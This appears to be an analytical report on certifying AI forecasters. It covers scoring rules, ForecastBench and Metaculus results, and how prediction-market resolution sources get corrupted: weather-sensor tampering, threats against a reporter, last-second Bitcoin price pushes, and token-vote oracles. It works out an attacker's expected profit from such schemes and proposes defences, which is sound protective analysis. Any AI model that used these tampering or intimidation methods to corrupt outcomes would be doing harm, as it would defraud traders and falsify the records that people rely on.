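# Manipulated outcomes and self-influencing predictions in the track records of AI forecasters

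## How forecasters earn a track record, and what the score takes for granted

A probabilistic forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30 per cent chance that a bill passes. One outcome cannot show whether that number was right, because events with a 30 per cent chance happen about three times in ten. Forecasters earn a reputation only over many questions, when someone compares their probabilities with the outcomes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing this after noticing, in the 1980s, how deeply eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that Tetlock's specialists predicted barely better than chance, but that he later described a small group of skilled people, whom he called superforecasters.

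An AI forecaster is an AI system, usually a language model with search tools and a set research procedure, that gives probabilities for future events. Several companies now sell access to such systems. Reading a forecaster's output is a poor way to judge its skill, because language models, like human experts, can write plausible reasons for a bad forecast as easily as for a good one. A buyer might therefore want a credential, a third party's public statement that the forecaster has shown a specified level of skill on specified kinds of questions. A credential can be no more reliable than the scores it is based on, and those scores depend on how someone recorded the outcomes.

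### From a question to a resolution

In early 2026 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, ran a tournament in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. One question asked whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement, the document that starts a US stock-market listing, before 15 March 2026. That title leaves it unclear whether a confidential filing would count. Question writers settle such details in resolution criteria and fine print, and they usually name a resolution source, the document, sensor, news report or price that will decide the answer.

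Metaculus gave its own bots a prompt containing the question's title, background, criteria and fine print, a summary of recent news, and the day's date. The model first had to write down how much time remained, what would happen if nothing changed, one scenario that would lead to No, and one that would lead to Yes. It then gave a probability between 0 and 100 on the last line.

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) formalize the same sequence in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. A query fixes the event, the resolution criterion and the resolution date. Before that date, the forecaster uses the information available at the time to report the probability that Z = 1, where Z is 1 if the question resolves Yes and 0 if No.

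The words "then available" matter for AI because a developer can test a system on questions that already have answers, and those answers may have leaked into the model's training data or search results. The Metaculus synthesis *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives this as a main reason to distrust earlier papers in which language models matched superforecasters. Tournaments and live benchmarks avoid most of the problem by asking about things nobody knows yet.

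When the date arrives, someone consults the source and issues the resolution, the official ruling on how the question turned out. Some questions never get a usable resolution. Metaculus excluded annulled questions, and others with resolution problems, from its comparison between bots and people.

### Two scores, and why honesty pays

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 on every question.

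The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The same 80 per cent forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not, and numbers nearer zero are better. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near 0 or 100 per cent. A forecaster who gives no chance to something that then happens receives the maximum Brier penalty of 1, but an infinite logarithmic penalty.

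Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. The proof for the Brier score is short. Let q be the probability that the forecaster believes and p the one it reports. Its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster has no control over the second term. The first term is never negative and is zero only when p = q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70 per cent and reports that number expects a score of 0.21. Reporting either 90 or 50 per cent instead raises the expected score to 0.25. The expected logarithmic score, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is highest when p = q.

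Neither score means much alone, because anyone can get a high average by answering easy questions. Evaluators have to give forecasters the same questions, or estimate how hard each question was and adjust the scores accordingly. Much of the current argument about AI forecasters is about which method the evaluator used.

### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from templates filled with data series such as share prices or conflict records. The other half come from forecasting platforms and from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a rough probability.

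In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of AI models. GPT-4.5, the best model tested in Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, had a Brier score of 0.101, while *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the superforecasters' score as 0.081. By July 2026 the gap had more or less closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from Cassi AI first among the AI entries, with xAI and Google DeepMind close behind, all of them statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary table covering only the data-series questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters, led by three from Torchcast.

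"Indistinguishable" here means that the Institute tested the hypothesis that each system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and could not reject it (p = 0.41 for Cassi, 0.14 to 0.16 for the others). This is weaker than showing that they are equal. Harford gives the scores on the benchmark's own index, where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50. In October 2026 the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8.

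However, the superforecasters and the AI systems did not answer the same questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems are forecasting now. The Forecasting Research Institute statistically adjusts for the difference in difficulty, but concedes that the adjustment gets less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for the fall of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* goes further and objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, when they normally discuss and revise their forecasts in teams. Good Judgment sells human superforecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the complaint is fair. Parity on ForecastBench therefore means matching superforecasters who worked largely without those advantages.

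Good Judgment also asks whether the leading systems are forecasting or mostly repeating the market price, which ForecastBench shows them. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked all 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of 11 August and found none that beat the price it was shown, after allowing for the number of tests. The two that came closest were a Cassi entry and the superforecaster median, so the result applies to humans as well as AI systems. It suggests that the market half of the benchmark is weak evidence of independent judgement.

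Metaculus has the cleaner comparison. Its paid "Pros", a team of ten top forecasters, answer some of the same questions as the bots, and the bots cannot see their forecasts. A head-to-head score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros did better. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots scored −20.03. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), an analysis for Metaculus, reports that the bot team scored −1.25 over 99 shared questions in spring 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a summer score of −0.26 (p = 0.935). In July, Good Judgment could still cite a large lead for the Pros at Metaculus, but that lead is now too small to detect.

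Those are team scores, but a credential would normally go to one forecaster. In the spring, the top individual bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team. In the summer, four of the ten Pros finished above every individual bot.

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament that ranks people and bots in one table, supports the same conclusion. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the AI firm Preseen, with which de Neufville works, came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville calls these "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests, which seems right because luck on a few questions can move a player many places. It also takes a specialised system to rank that high, since Metaculus's own bot, a Claude model with a news feed, came 33rd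 of 1,130 in the spring. The fall Cup has no result yet, as it is scheduled to end on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that as of November AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, which is a stronger claim than the Metaculus figures suggest. The leaders are mostly specialised systems from start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, with general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. Alexander is more cautious about other kinds of question. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions (if this party wins, how likely is a crash?), and nobody has measured how well it answers causal ones. Human and AI forecasters have both done badly on questions about AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters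 of both kinds gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would, within the year, solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Alexander lists this forecast among their underestimates.

### Who would rely on a credential

The likely users of a forecaster's credential are people who have to act before the outcome is known. A ministry could use one to choose between suppliers, and a newspaper could use one to decide whether to put a forecast in a headline. Alexander has grantmakers and AI policy in mind, where a trusted forecaster could directly influence decisions about money. Traders need a credential less because they can look at profits and losses.

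Most of these readers want help with questions the forecaster wasn't tested on. de Neufville observes that a single probability is often of little use to a decision maker, who also needs to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances. A record built on yes-or-no questions that close within a few months is indirect evidence of how well a forecaster gives that kind of advice. It is still better evidence than a sales pitch, provided the record measures skill.

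### Two assumptions under the arithmetic

A track record is reliable only if the recorded outcomes match what happened. The scoring formulas use the question's resolution, not the event itself. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, Z stands for an affirmative resolution, so a forecaster who predicts the event correctly still gets a bad score if the question is resolved incorrectly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the ForecastBench leaderboard, notes that ForecastBench takes in questions and resolutions every night from sources including Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. An incorrect resolution on one of those platforms, if nobody catches it, could affect the scores of every system that answered the question.

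The other assumption is that the forecast did not affect the outcome. The proof above makes this assumption when it varies p while holding q fixed. If an event becomes more likely because a forecaster said it was likely, q changes with p and the argument for honest reporting no longer holds. Xu and colleagues list feedback between deployed forecasts and the outcomes they predict among the problems that still need methods.

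The assumptions can fail in three ways. The crudest is a falsified record. For example, a bettor could heat the thermometer used to settle a temperature market, so that the official data show a hot afternoon on a cool day. A forecaster who correctly predicted a cool day would then lose points.

Alternatively, someone with a stake in the event may cause it. For example, a man who has bet that a spectator will interrupt the cup final runs onto the pitch himself. The record of the event is accurate, and video would confirm it. If he works for the forecaster, or placed his bet to make its prediction come true, the second assumption fails. If he is a stranger, both assumptions still hold, but the score now partly measures how well the forecaster predicts what bettors will do, which is probably not the skill the credential is meant to certify.

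A forecast can also change the event it predicts without anyone cheating. If a trusted AI forecaster publishes a 70 per cent chance that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz on the general worry, that the only sure way to know where a person will be tomorrow is to put them there. A credential makes this effect more likely because it gives people a reason to act on the forecast, and the forecaster may have earned it when few people were paying attention. The effect can also worsen the forecaster's score. If it gives a 70 per cent chance of an epidemic and a health ministry responds by vaccinating in time, the question resolves No and the forecaster takes a Brier penalty of 0.49, even though its warning helped prevent the epidemic.

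## Choosing outcome sources that bettors cannot profitably corrupt

A certifier has to choose resolution sources before anyone knows how the questions will turn out, and a source that is accurate in ordinary use may not stay accurate once money depends on it. A thermometer that is good enough for pilots becomes a poor resolution source if someone can earn $20,000 by warming it. Benchmarks that import market resolutions are exposed to the same manipulation.

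### The attacker's sum

Prediction-market contracts on an unlikely outcome are cheap, and each one that wins typically pays $1. Suppose an attacker spends S dollars on N contracts, and that interfering with the source will make them pay out with probability s. Interfering costs C dollars, a figure that includes equipment, bribes and the expected penalty for getting caught. The attacker's expected profit is

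sN − S − C.

An attacker gains more per dollar when contracts are cheaper, because $119 buys 238 contracts at 50 cents each but 23,800 at half a cent each.

Someone did buy at about that price in April 2026. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), a user of the prediction market Polymarket bet $119 on the temperature in Paris and made a $21,398 profit when an airport sensor recorded a sudden jump. If each contract paid $1, the user had bought about 21,500 contracts at 0.55 cents each.

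Nobody has shown that this user touched the sensor, but a position like this would be valuable to someone willing to tamper with it. If tampering had an even chance of working, the expected payout would be about $10,760, leaving about $10,640 after the stake to cover other costs. A lighter or a hair dryer costs very little, so C is nearly all legal risk. An attacker who expected a 10 per cent chance of a penalty worth $50,000 would face an expected cost of $5,000 and go ahead. At a 25 per cent chance, the expected cost rises to $12,500 and the attack is no longer profitable.

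### One thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Polymarket settled its bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris using readings from one station of the national weather service, Météo-France, at Charles de Gaulle airport. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports station data showing unexpected evening jumps of 4°C on 6 April and 5°C on 15 April. On 15 April, the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and begun to fall. It then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while the humidity dropped abruptly. Bets on the two days' temperatures totaled about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount for Paris that month.

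Most outlets agree on those dates. Mealha, in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win*, puts the second jump on 19 April, but Polymarket changed stations that day, so Mealha probably confused the two events. The station's data support 15 April. Reports of the winnings on 6 April also differ. Mealha gives almost €30,000, while Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, give $14,000.

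The evidence that the readings were false is strong. Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, found no other station in the area that recorded the jump. Météo-France inspected the station and filed a police complaint alleging tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that it based the complaint on the sensor data and on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments."

The evidence against any particular person is much weaker. NPR reports that the winning bet on 15 April was 20 times the user's typical wager and that the user later deleted the account. This is suspicious, but it does not prove that the user tampered with the sensor. The use of a hair dryer is a guess from online forums. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May. In July, the French gambling regulator, ANJ, still said only that someone may have hacked the sensors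 (*Promotion of illegal gambling services*, 2026). By then ANJ had ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket's website, and it complained that the platform did not verify its users' identities. Anonymity reduces C because investigators have to identify the bettor before anyone can impose a penalty.

Polymarket now settles its Paris bets with a sensor at Le Bourget airport. Mealha reports that it did not cancel the April contracts or refund the losing bets, so the disputed readings still decide those contracts. The new bets still depend on a single sensor, so unless Le Bourget is much better guarded, C is about what it was before.

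### A reporter as the resolution source

Bettors can alter a news report without equipment, by pressuring whoever wrote it. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a war correspondent at the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near Beit Shemesh, outside Jerusalem, and hurt nobody. Polymarket had a market on whether an Iranian missile would strike Israel that day. The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) describes the rules that made Fabian's short post important. Intercepted missiles did not count as strikes, and No would win if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours.

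The Israeli army's daily report mentioned no strike on 10 March, and some bettors argued that the explosion was debris from an interception, so Fabian's post was the main obstacle to a No resolution. Strangers began asking him to correct it, politely at first. One then threatened his life and his family, offered him money, and sent a countdown of the minutes he had left to "update the lie". Fabian went to the police and published an account of the threats instead of changing the post.

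The reported stakes vary because some are amounts bet and others are potential winnings, and they cover different times and bettors. According to the Post's analysis, about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March. Bettors wagered another $7 million over the following days, while holders of a cryptocurrency token debated how they would vote to settle the dispute. The Post found two traders who stood to win $1.6 million and $1.3 million on Yes, and two who would each win about $400,000 on No. The man who threatened Fabian claimed to have $900,000 on No. If that was true, each percentage point that his threats added to the chance of a No was worth at least $9,000 to him.

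Fabian told the Post he was confident that a warhead had caused the blast, because of its size and the army's verbal confirmation to him. But he also said that he would not usually follow up on a minor explosion, and that he briefly considered changing the post because the detail "doesn't really matter". That detail was a bad basis for a resolution because newspapers check what their readers care about, and few readers cared whether a harmless explosion in a forest came from a whole missile or a piece of one.

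Polymarket condemned the harassment. It said it had banned the accounts of everyone involved and would give their details to the authorities. Bans are a weak deterrent if users can open new accounts, so the threat of prosecution probably matters more.

### Pushing the price that settles the bet

A bettor can also change the thing the source measures. In February 2026 Polymarket began offering a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. Until August, Polymarket settled each contract by comparing a single reading at the start of the window with a single reading at the end, both from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges.

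A trader who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to lift its price over the line. This costs money, because the trader pays slightly more than the going price and the price then falls back. But the contract pays either nothing or the full dollar, so a tiny price movement can be worth a lot. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), a late push is worthwhile when it raises the contract's expected payoff by more than the extra price paid for the Bitcoin. This happens only when the price is already close to the line.

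Dai and colleagues released the study in June and revised it in November. They matched over 60 million trade records for the contract with trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. The records are public because Polymarket's trades settle on a blockchain. They compared July to early October 2025, before Polymarket had any of these short Bitcoin contracts, with the eight weeks after the five-minute contract began on 12 February 2026.

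Once the contract existed, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of a window rose by about 50 per cent relative to the rest of the window. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in the 6 per cent of windows where the contract was priced between 40 and 60 cents shortly before the close, when a push was most likely to change the result. Ordinary traders reacting to the clock could explain a general increase, but they would be less likely to cause this concentration. Price moves caused by real news also tend to last, but about a quarter of the final movement in those windows reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others.

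Dai and colleagues identified windows that someone had probably manipulated by dividing the trading imbalance in the last ten seconds by the typical imbalance earlier in the same window. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 windows, as manipulated. The measure doesn't use the contract's price or outcome, so it doesn't automatically select surprising results. The table shows how often the less likely side won, with and without a late push in its favour, before and after Polymarket changed its settlement rule.

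| Contract price of the favoured side | Underdog wins, normal windows, Feb–Apr | Underdog wins after a push, Feb–Apr | Underdog wins, normal windows, Aug–Oct | Underdog wins after a push, Aug–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41.4% | 65.4% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| 60–70 cents | 29.1% | 68.3% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| 70–80 cents | 17.7% | 54.3% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| 80–90 cents | 8.7% | 54.4% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
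| 90 cents or more | 1.0% | 34.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

In the spring, a side that traders had priced at 90 cents or more with ten seconds left normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost about a third of the time when someone pushed the underlying price against it. (For the later period, the prices are from 60 seconds before the close.) These loss rates do not prove intent on their own, because a large burst of buying can move the underlying price across the threshold whatever the motive. The stronger evidence is that the bursts were largest where they would be profitable and that the price then fell back.

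Dai and colleagues also consider whether the trades were hedges by market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell the contract. A market maker who has sold many Up contracts might buy Bitcoin to offset the risk. But small changes in the Bitcoin price hardly affect the value of a contract priced above 90 cents, so there is little to hedge, and a hedger would normally buy gradually rather than all at once in the last ten seconds.

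The money went mostly from retail traders to a small group. Dai and colleagues classify as manipulators the 821 wallets, out of about 243,000, that took part in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. These wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and roughly broke even in the rest. Retail traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows, and market makers lost $0.6 million. These totals are less secure than the win rates, because the wallets were selected partly for their profits in the manipulated windows, so as a group they were certain to show a profit there. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 821 may have been lucky.

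In their model, ordinary buyers lose even if they never trade with a manipulator. Traders on the Bitcoin exchange come to suspect that late purchases are attempts to manipulate the price and respond less to all of them, so a genuine late recovery is less likely to reach the level at which the contract pays. In one worked example, this reduces a fair contract's chance of paying from 50 to 47 per cent.

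Two remedies suggested in the study have some evidence behind them. The first is a longer contract, which gives the price more time to move away from the line before anyone can push it. In Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which used the same settlement rule, the last-ten-second imbalance rose by only about 7 per cent, with no detectable effect on the price. The second is to settle on an average. Polymarket announced this change a month after the study first appeared, and since 14 August it has settled the five-minute contract on average prices over 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much.

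The change seems to have worked. Afterwards, the late imbalance was no larger in close windows than in others, and pushes no longer helped the underdog (right-hand columns of the table). Dai and colleagues followed 921 wallets that met their definition of a manipulator in the 79 days before the change. These wallets made $7.4 million in manipulated windows during those 79 days, but only $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Any group chosen for past winnings would show part of that drop, but luck cannot explain why the imbalance stopped concentrating in close windows. Dai and colleagues also found little sign that traders had adapted by spreading their purchases over the full minute.

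### Events that one person can bring about

In the Bitcoin case, the resolution source reported a real price, which the bettors had moved. Some events are far easier to cause than a movement in the Bitcoin market. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of prediction-market design, mentions a Polymarket market on which words Donald Trump would use in an address to Congress. The bets on "Canada" and on "beautiful" being said at least ten times resolved Yes, and the bet on "Bitcoin" resolved No. There is no suggestion that anyone rigged it. But a speaker or speechwriter who had bet on "Bitcoin" could have won by adding one sentence to the speech, and every transcript would have shown the word.

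Rahman and colleagues describe a larger market that depended on one person's choice. In October 2024, traders exchanged $44 million in contracts on whom an HBO documentary would name as Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. The director knew the answer and could presumably have changed it if there was still time to edit the film. He said he did not bet and had advised his team not to. Prices showed no obvious sign of inside information, and the man the film named, Peter Todd, was not among the 15 candidates Polymarket first listed. Other people tried to influence the price with a fake leaked email and fake closing credits, but had little effect. The market avoided corruption partly because the director showed restraint, which a certifier cannot count on.

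A certifier cannot exclude every question about human decisions, because they make up most political and business questions. It can still use the attacker's calculation to choose among them, with C as the cost of causing the event. For adding a word to a speech, C is close to zero. Changing a central bank's interest rate for the sake of a bet would require several officials to agree, and each could lose a career over it. Questions about events as easy to cause as a word in a speech do not belong in a track record, even if the transcript is accurate.

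### Testing a source before admitting a question

Some questions are unsuitable even if nobody tries to manipulate them, because no source can establish the answer. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a market on whether an American strike had destroyed an Iranian nuclear facility. The two governments disagreed, and no neutral party could visit the site. Rahman and colleagues recommend avoiding such questions or adding "unverified" as a possible outcome. Avoiding them is safer for a track record, since a forecaster's score should not depend on how well it predicts which government a referee will believe.

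If sources do exist, a question should use several that a single act of interference could not corrupt together. If a Paris question used the middle reading of three stations at different sites, an attacker would normally have to tamper with two of them on the same day. If each attempt had an even chance of working, independently of the other, both would succeed a quarter of the time, and the position that cost $119 would have an expected payout of about $5,380. With legal risk valued at $5,000 per site, the attacker would expect to lose about $4,740, compared with an expected gain of more than $5,600 from tampering with the single sensor.

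Using the middle reading does not fully protect questions that depend on a single degree. If the true readings are 18.2, 18.4 and 18.8°C, someone who heats the coolest station above 18.8°C raises the middle reading from 18.4 to 18.8, which rounds to 19 rather than 18. The question should therefore depend on a difference much larger than the usual gap between stations.

Sources can also be less independent than they look. Chainlink combined prices from many exchanges, but bettors could still move the result by trading on just one, because arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between exchanges, keep the prices close together. Five newspapers that repeat one reporter's account of a missile strike count as one source, and so do three thermometers on the same airfield if the same visitor can reach them all.

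Averaging over time makes brief interference less useful. A daily maximum is about the most vulnerable statistic to bet on, because one minute of false readings can decide it. The jump on 15 April raised the day's maximum by 3.1°C. A false 5°C increase lasting 12 minutes would have raised the 24-hour average by only 5 × 12/1,440, or about 0.04°C. Financial exchanges already use this kind of protection. Dai and colleagues note that CME Group settles its hourly event contracts on average prices over the last 30 or 60 seconds, and that Nasdaq's new yes-or-no options on its Nasdaq-100 index settle at the price from its closing auction, which pools many traders' orders. Averaging protects less against lasting interference, such as a sensor that someone has recalibrated to read slightly high.

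The certifier should then compare the cost of corrupting the source with the market's open interest, the money held in its outstanding contracts. An attacker cannot win more than that, so if corrupting the source would cost more than the open interest, the source is safe from anyone whose only motive is profit from that market. Few thermometers would pass this strict test. A looser one compares the cost with the largest position that someone could realistically buy on the unlikely side. Trading volume is a poor substitute for either figure because it counts a contract again each time it changes hands.

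A certifier can easily underestimate the money at stake. Several markets may use the same source, and so may businesses outside betting. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali, one of the people who reported the Paris anomalies, was watching the airport station because his firm certifies insurance policies there that pay out when the weather meets set conditions. Small markets can also repeat. Suspected manipulators gained an average of only about $5,100 per manipulated Bitcoin window, but there were 288 windows a day. The Fabian market grew from about $200,000 to more than $7 million after the event, so a check made when the question opened would have missed nearly all of the incentive. The certifier should check the amount at stake again before resolution and publish in advance the amount at which it will drop a question, so that it can't choose to drop the ones its favoured forecaster got wrong.

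A question with no market attached is safer, but the company that sells an AI forecaster may still have a reason to manipulate the outcome. A good track record may be worth more to that company than any bettor could win by tampering with a thermometer, so estimates of the gain from manipulation should include the record's value.

Finally, the question should specify a fallback source and exactly when it takes over. For a weather question, a second station might decide the outcome if the first station's reading differs from those of its neighbours by more than a set amount, or if the agency that runs the first station withdraws the reading. Rahman and colleagues suggest writing such rules, with ranked sources, time limits and default outcomes, in a form that software could check for gaps, but they list this as an open research problem.

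The default outcome should be chosen carefully. In the Fabian market, a lack of confirmation meant a win for No, which gave No bettors a reason to silence the person who had confirmed the strike. They would have had less to gain if a lack of confirmation had annulled the question instead. A certifier can also wait before finalizing a score, because nobody expects a payout from a track record. News of Météo-France's complaint appeared about a week after the second jump. That was too late for Polymarket's bettors, but a certifier that kept scores provisional for a month could still have corrected the score.

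## How Polymarket's token vote settles disputed outcomes

Even when the evidence is good, someone has to decide how a question resolves before a prediction market can pay out. The procedure for deciding this is called an oracle. For most questions, Polymarket uses UMA, a blockchain-based system with its own cryptocurrency token, also named UMA. The token holders who argued over the missile near Beit Shemesh were UMA voters.

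### From proposal to payout

When the outcome of a market seems clear, someone proposes it to UMA and puts down a bond, typically $750. Most markets now accept proposals only from approved addresses, according to Polymarket Guide's *Whitelist*, although Polymarket still tells users that anyone can propose an outcome. A two-hour challenge window then opens. If nobody objects, the proposal becomes the resolution and the winning contracts pay out without a vote, even if nobody but the proposer has checked the answer.

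Anyone who objects to a proposed outcome must post a bond the same size as the proposer's. The first dispute opens a new round with a new proposal, so an honest mistake can be corrected without a vote. If someone also disputes the second proposal, token holders vote on the outcome. The loser of a dispute forfeits the bond, and the winner receives half of it.

Token holders also vote on the first disputed proposal, but the software that connects UMA to Polymarket's contracts discards the result and uses the answer from the replacement round. This is true of both the older software and the new version for Polymarket's latest contracts, which the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited in July.

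Before the decisive vote, traders and voters spend 24 to 48 hours posting evidence on Discord, a chat service. Voters then have 24 hours to submit a scrambled vote and another 24 hours to reveal it. Each vote is weighted by the number of tokens the voter has staked, or locked into the system. Besides Yes and No, voters can answer that the proposal came too early. Under the rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a result stands only if at least 5 million tokens vote and at least 65 per cent of all staked tokens back the same answer. Otherwise the question moves to the next round. A market that goes through two disputes takes four to six days to settle, and trading continues in the meantime.

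Polymarket can intervene by publishing "additional context", which clarifies the rules and which voters should take into account. Under its policy, a clarification cannot change the fundamental intent of the question. The software that OpenZeppelin audited gives the operators further powers. A trusted "resolver" has to record the final result but has no deadline for doing so, and a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can enter a result by a separate route.

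### Voting for the answer that others will choose

UMA has no independent record of the right answer, so it counts a vote as correct if it matches the winning side. According to UMA's *FAQs*, voters who vote wrongly or miss a vote lose 0.1 per cent of their stake to those who voted with the winning side. The justification is that voters will settle on a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without consulting each other because each expects the rest to choose it. If the evidence is plain, the truth is the easiest answer to settle on.

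The incentive depends only on how other people will vote. Suppose a voter has staked tokens worth $50,000, so that losing a vote costs $50. The voter is 80 per cent sure that No is right but thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Yes will win. The expected penalty is 0.7 × $50 = $35 for voting No and 0.3 × $50 = $15 for voting Yes. Leaving aside the winners' share of the penalties, the voter does better financially by voting Yes whenever Yes is more likely than not to win, however confident they are that No is right.

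A conscientious voter could easily ignore a difference of $20, but the penalties add up. In a Barron's investigation, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, Devor (2026) counted 354 UMA votes tied to Polymarket in March 2026. With a penalty of 0.1 per cent for each vote, someone who missed or lost all of them would have forfeited about 30 per cent of their stake in a month. To avoid that, a voter has to judge more than eleven disputes a day, and the quickest way to do so is to look for signs of how others will vote.

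Voters can announce their votes on Discord, although UMA points out that votes stay secret until the reveal so that voters cannot copy each other. One market Devor examined had about $12 million in bets on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump had told reporters that he had spoken to Xi, but Chinese state media, which usually report such calls, never confirmed one. On 29 March the price of Yes rose as high as 96.5 cents without any new reports about a call, apparently because a voter with roughly 10 per cent of the vote had announced a Yes on Discord. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved No. The evidence about the call had hardly changed, so the voters were probably reacting to Polymarket's statement.

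Oxford Law Blogs (2026) published the more general objection that most disputes have no Schelling point, because the parties would have little reason to pay for a dispute if the right answer were obvious. This is too strong for UMA, where many disputes are about proposals that someone submitted too soon. But it fits the remaining disputes fairly well, and those are the ones that could damage a track record.

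UMA's last defence against a corrupt ruling is the value of its token. Such a ruling should make the price collapse, and voters would share the loss because they cannot withdraw their stake for a week. UMA says that an attacker would need 65 per cent of all tokens, which would have cost about $30 million at the May 2026 price if buying so many did not raise it. But the voting rule refers to 65 per cent of *staked* tokens, which is fewer. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, add that the fall in the token's price is unrelated to what an attacker gains from a particular market, and that it does not compensate the traders who were cheated. They also point out that a corrupt voter would buy contracts on the losing side once the true outcome is clear, because they then sell for almost nothing.

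### The Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025, Polymarket traders traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would accept a mineral deal with the United States by the end of the month. The two governments were still negotiating, and Liu and colleagues found no qualifying agreement in the public evidence. Someone proposed Yes anyway, others challenged it, and the token vote settled on Yes.

The case for Yes was weak. Those voting Yes could point to talk from Washington that a signature was near, but this was at best a reason to expect a deal. Those voting No could point out that neither government had announced one and that the deadline had not yet passed, so the right ruling when the proposal arrived was "too early".

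Reports at the time traced about a quarter of the votes to a single large holder. That is not a majority, so other voters must have voted the same way. Some may have believed in the deal, but a voter who saw a large holder backing Yes also had a financial reason to follow. Polymarket did not defend the result. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* quotes the company's promise to build systems and monitoring so that this "doesn't repeat itself".

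This is the clearest kind of error in a track record. A forecaster who gave the deal a 5 per cent chance should have had a Brier score of 0.0025 on the question, but the score is 0.9025 because the outcome was recorded as Yes.

### Zelenskyy's suit

A much larger market asked whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, would wear a suit before July 2025. The rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting and did not define "suit". In late June he appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket that many news outlets called a suit. The first proposed resolution was Yes, but after nine days and several disputes, the market resolved No.

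Bettors on Yes had the stronger case if the test was what reputable outlets reported, because they could cite many articles calling the outfit a suit. Bettors on No could cite a precedent, since in May UMA had settled an earlier version of the market by ruling that a similar outfit was not a suit. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one.

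Following precedent is a respectable way to settle the meaning of an unclear word, and courts often do it. But a voter who had no opinion about the clothing and only wanted to match the majority would also follow precedent, so the result doesn't show why voters did.

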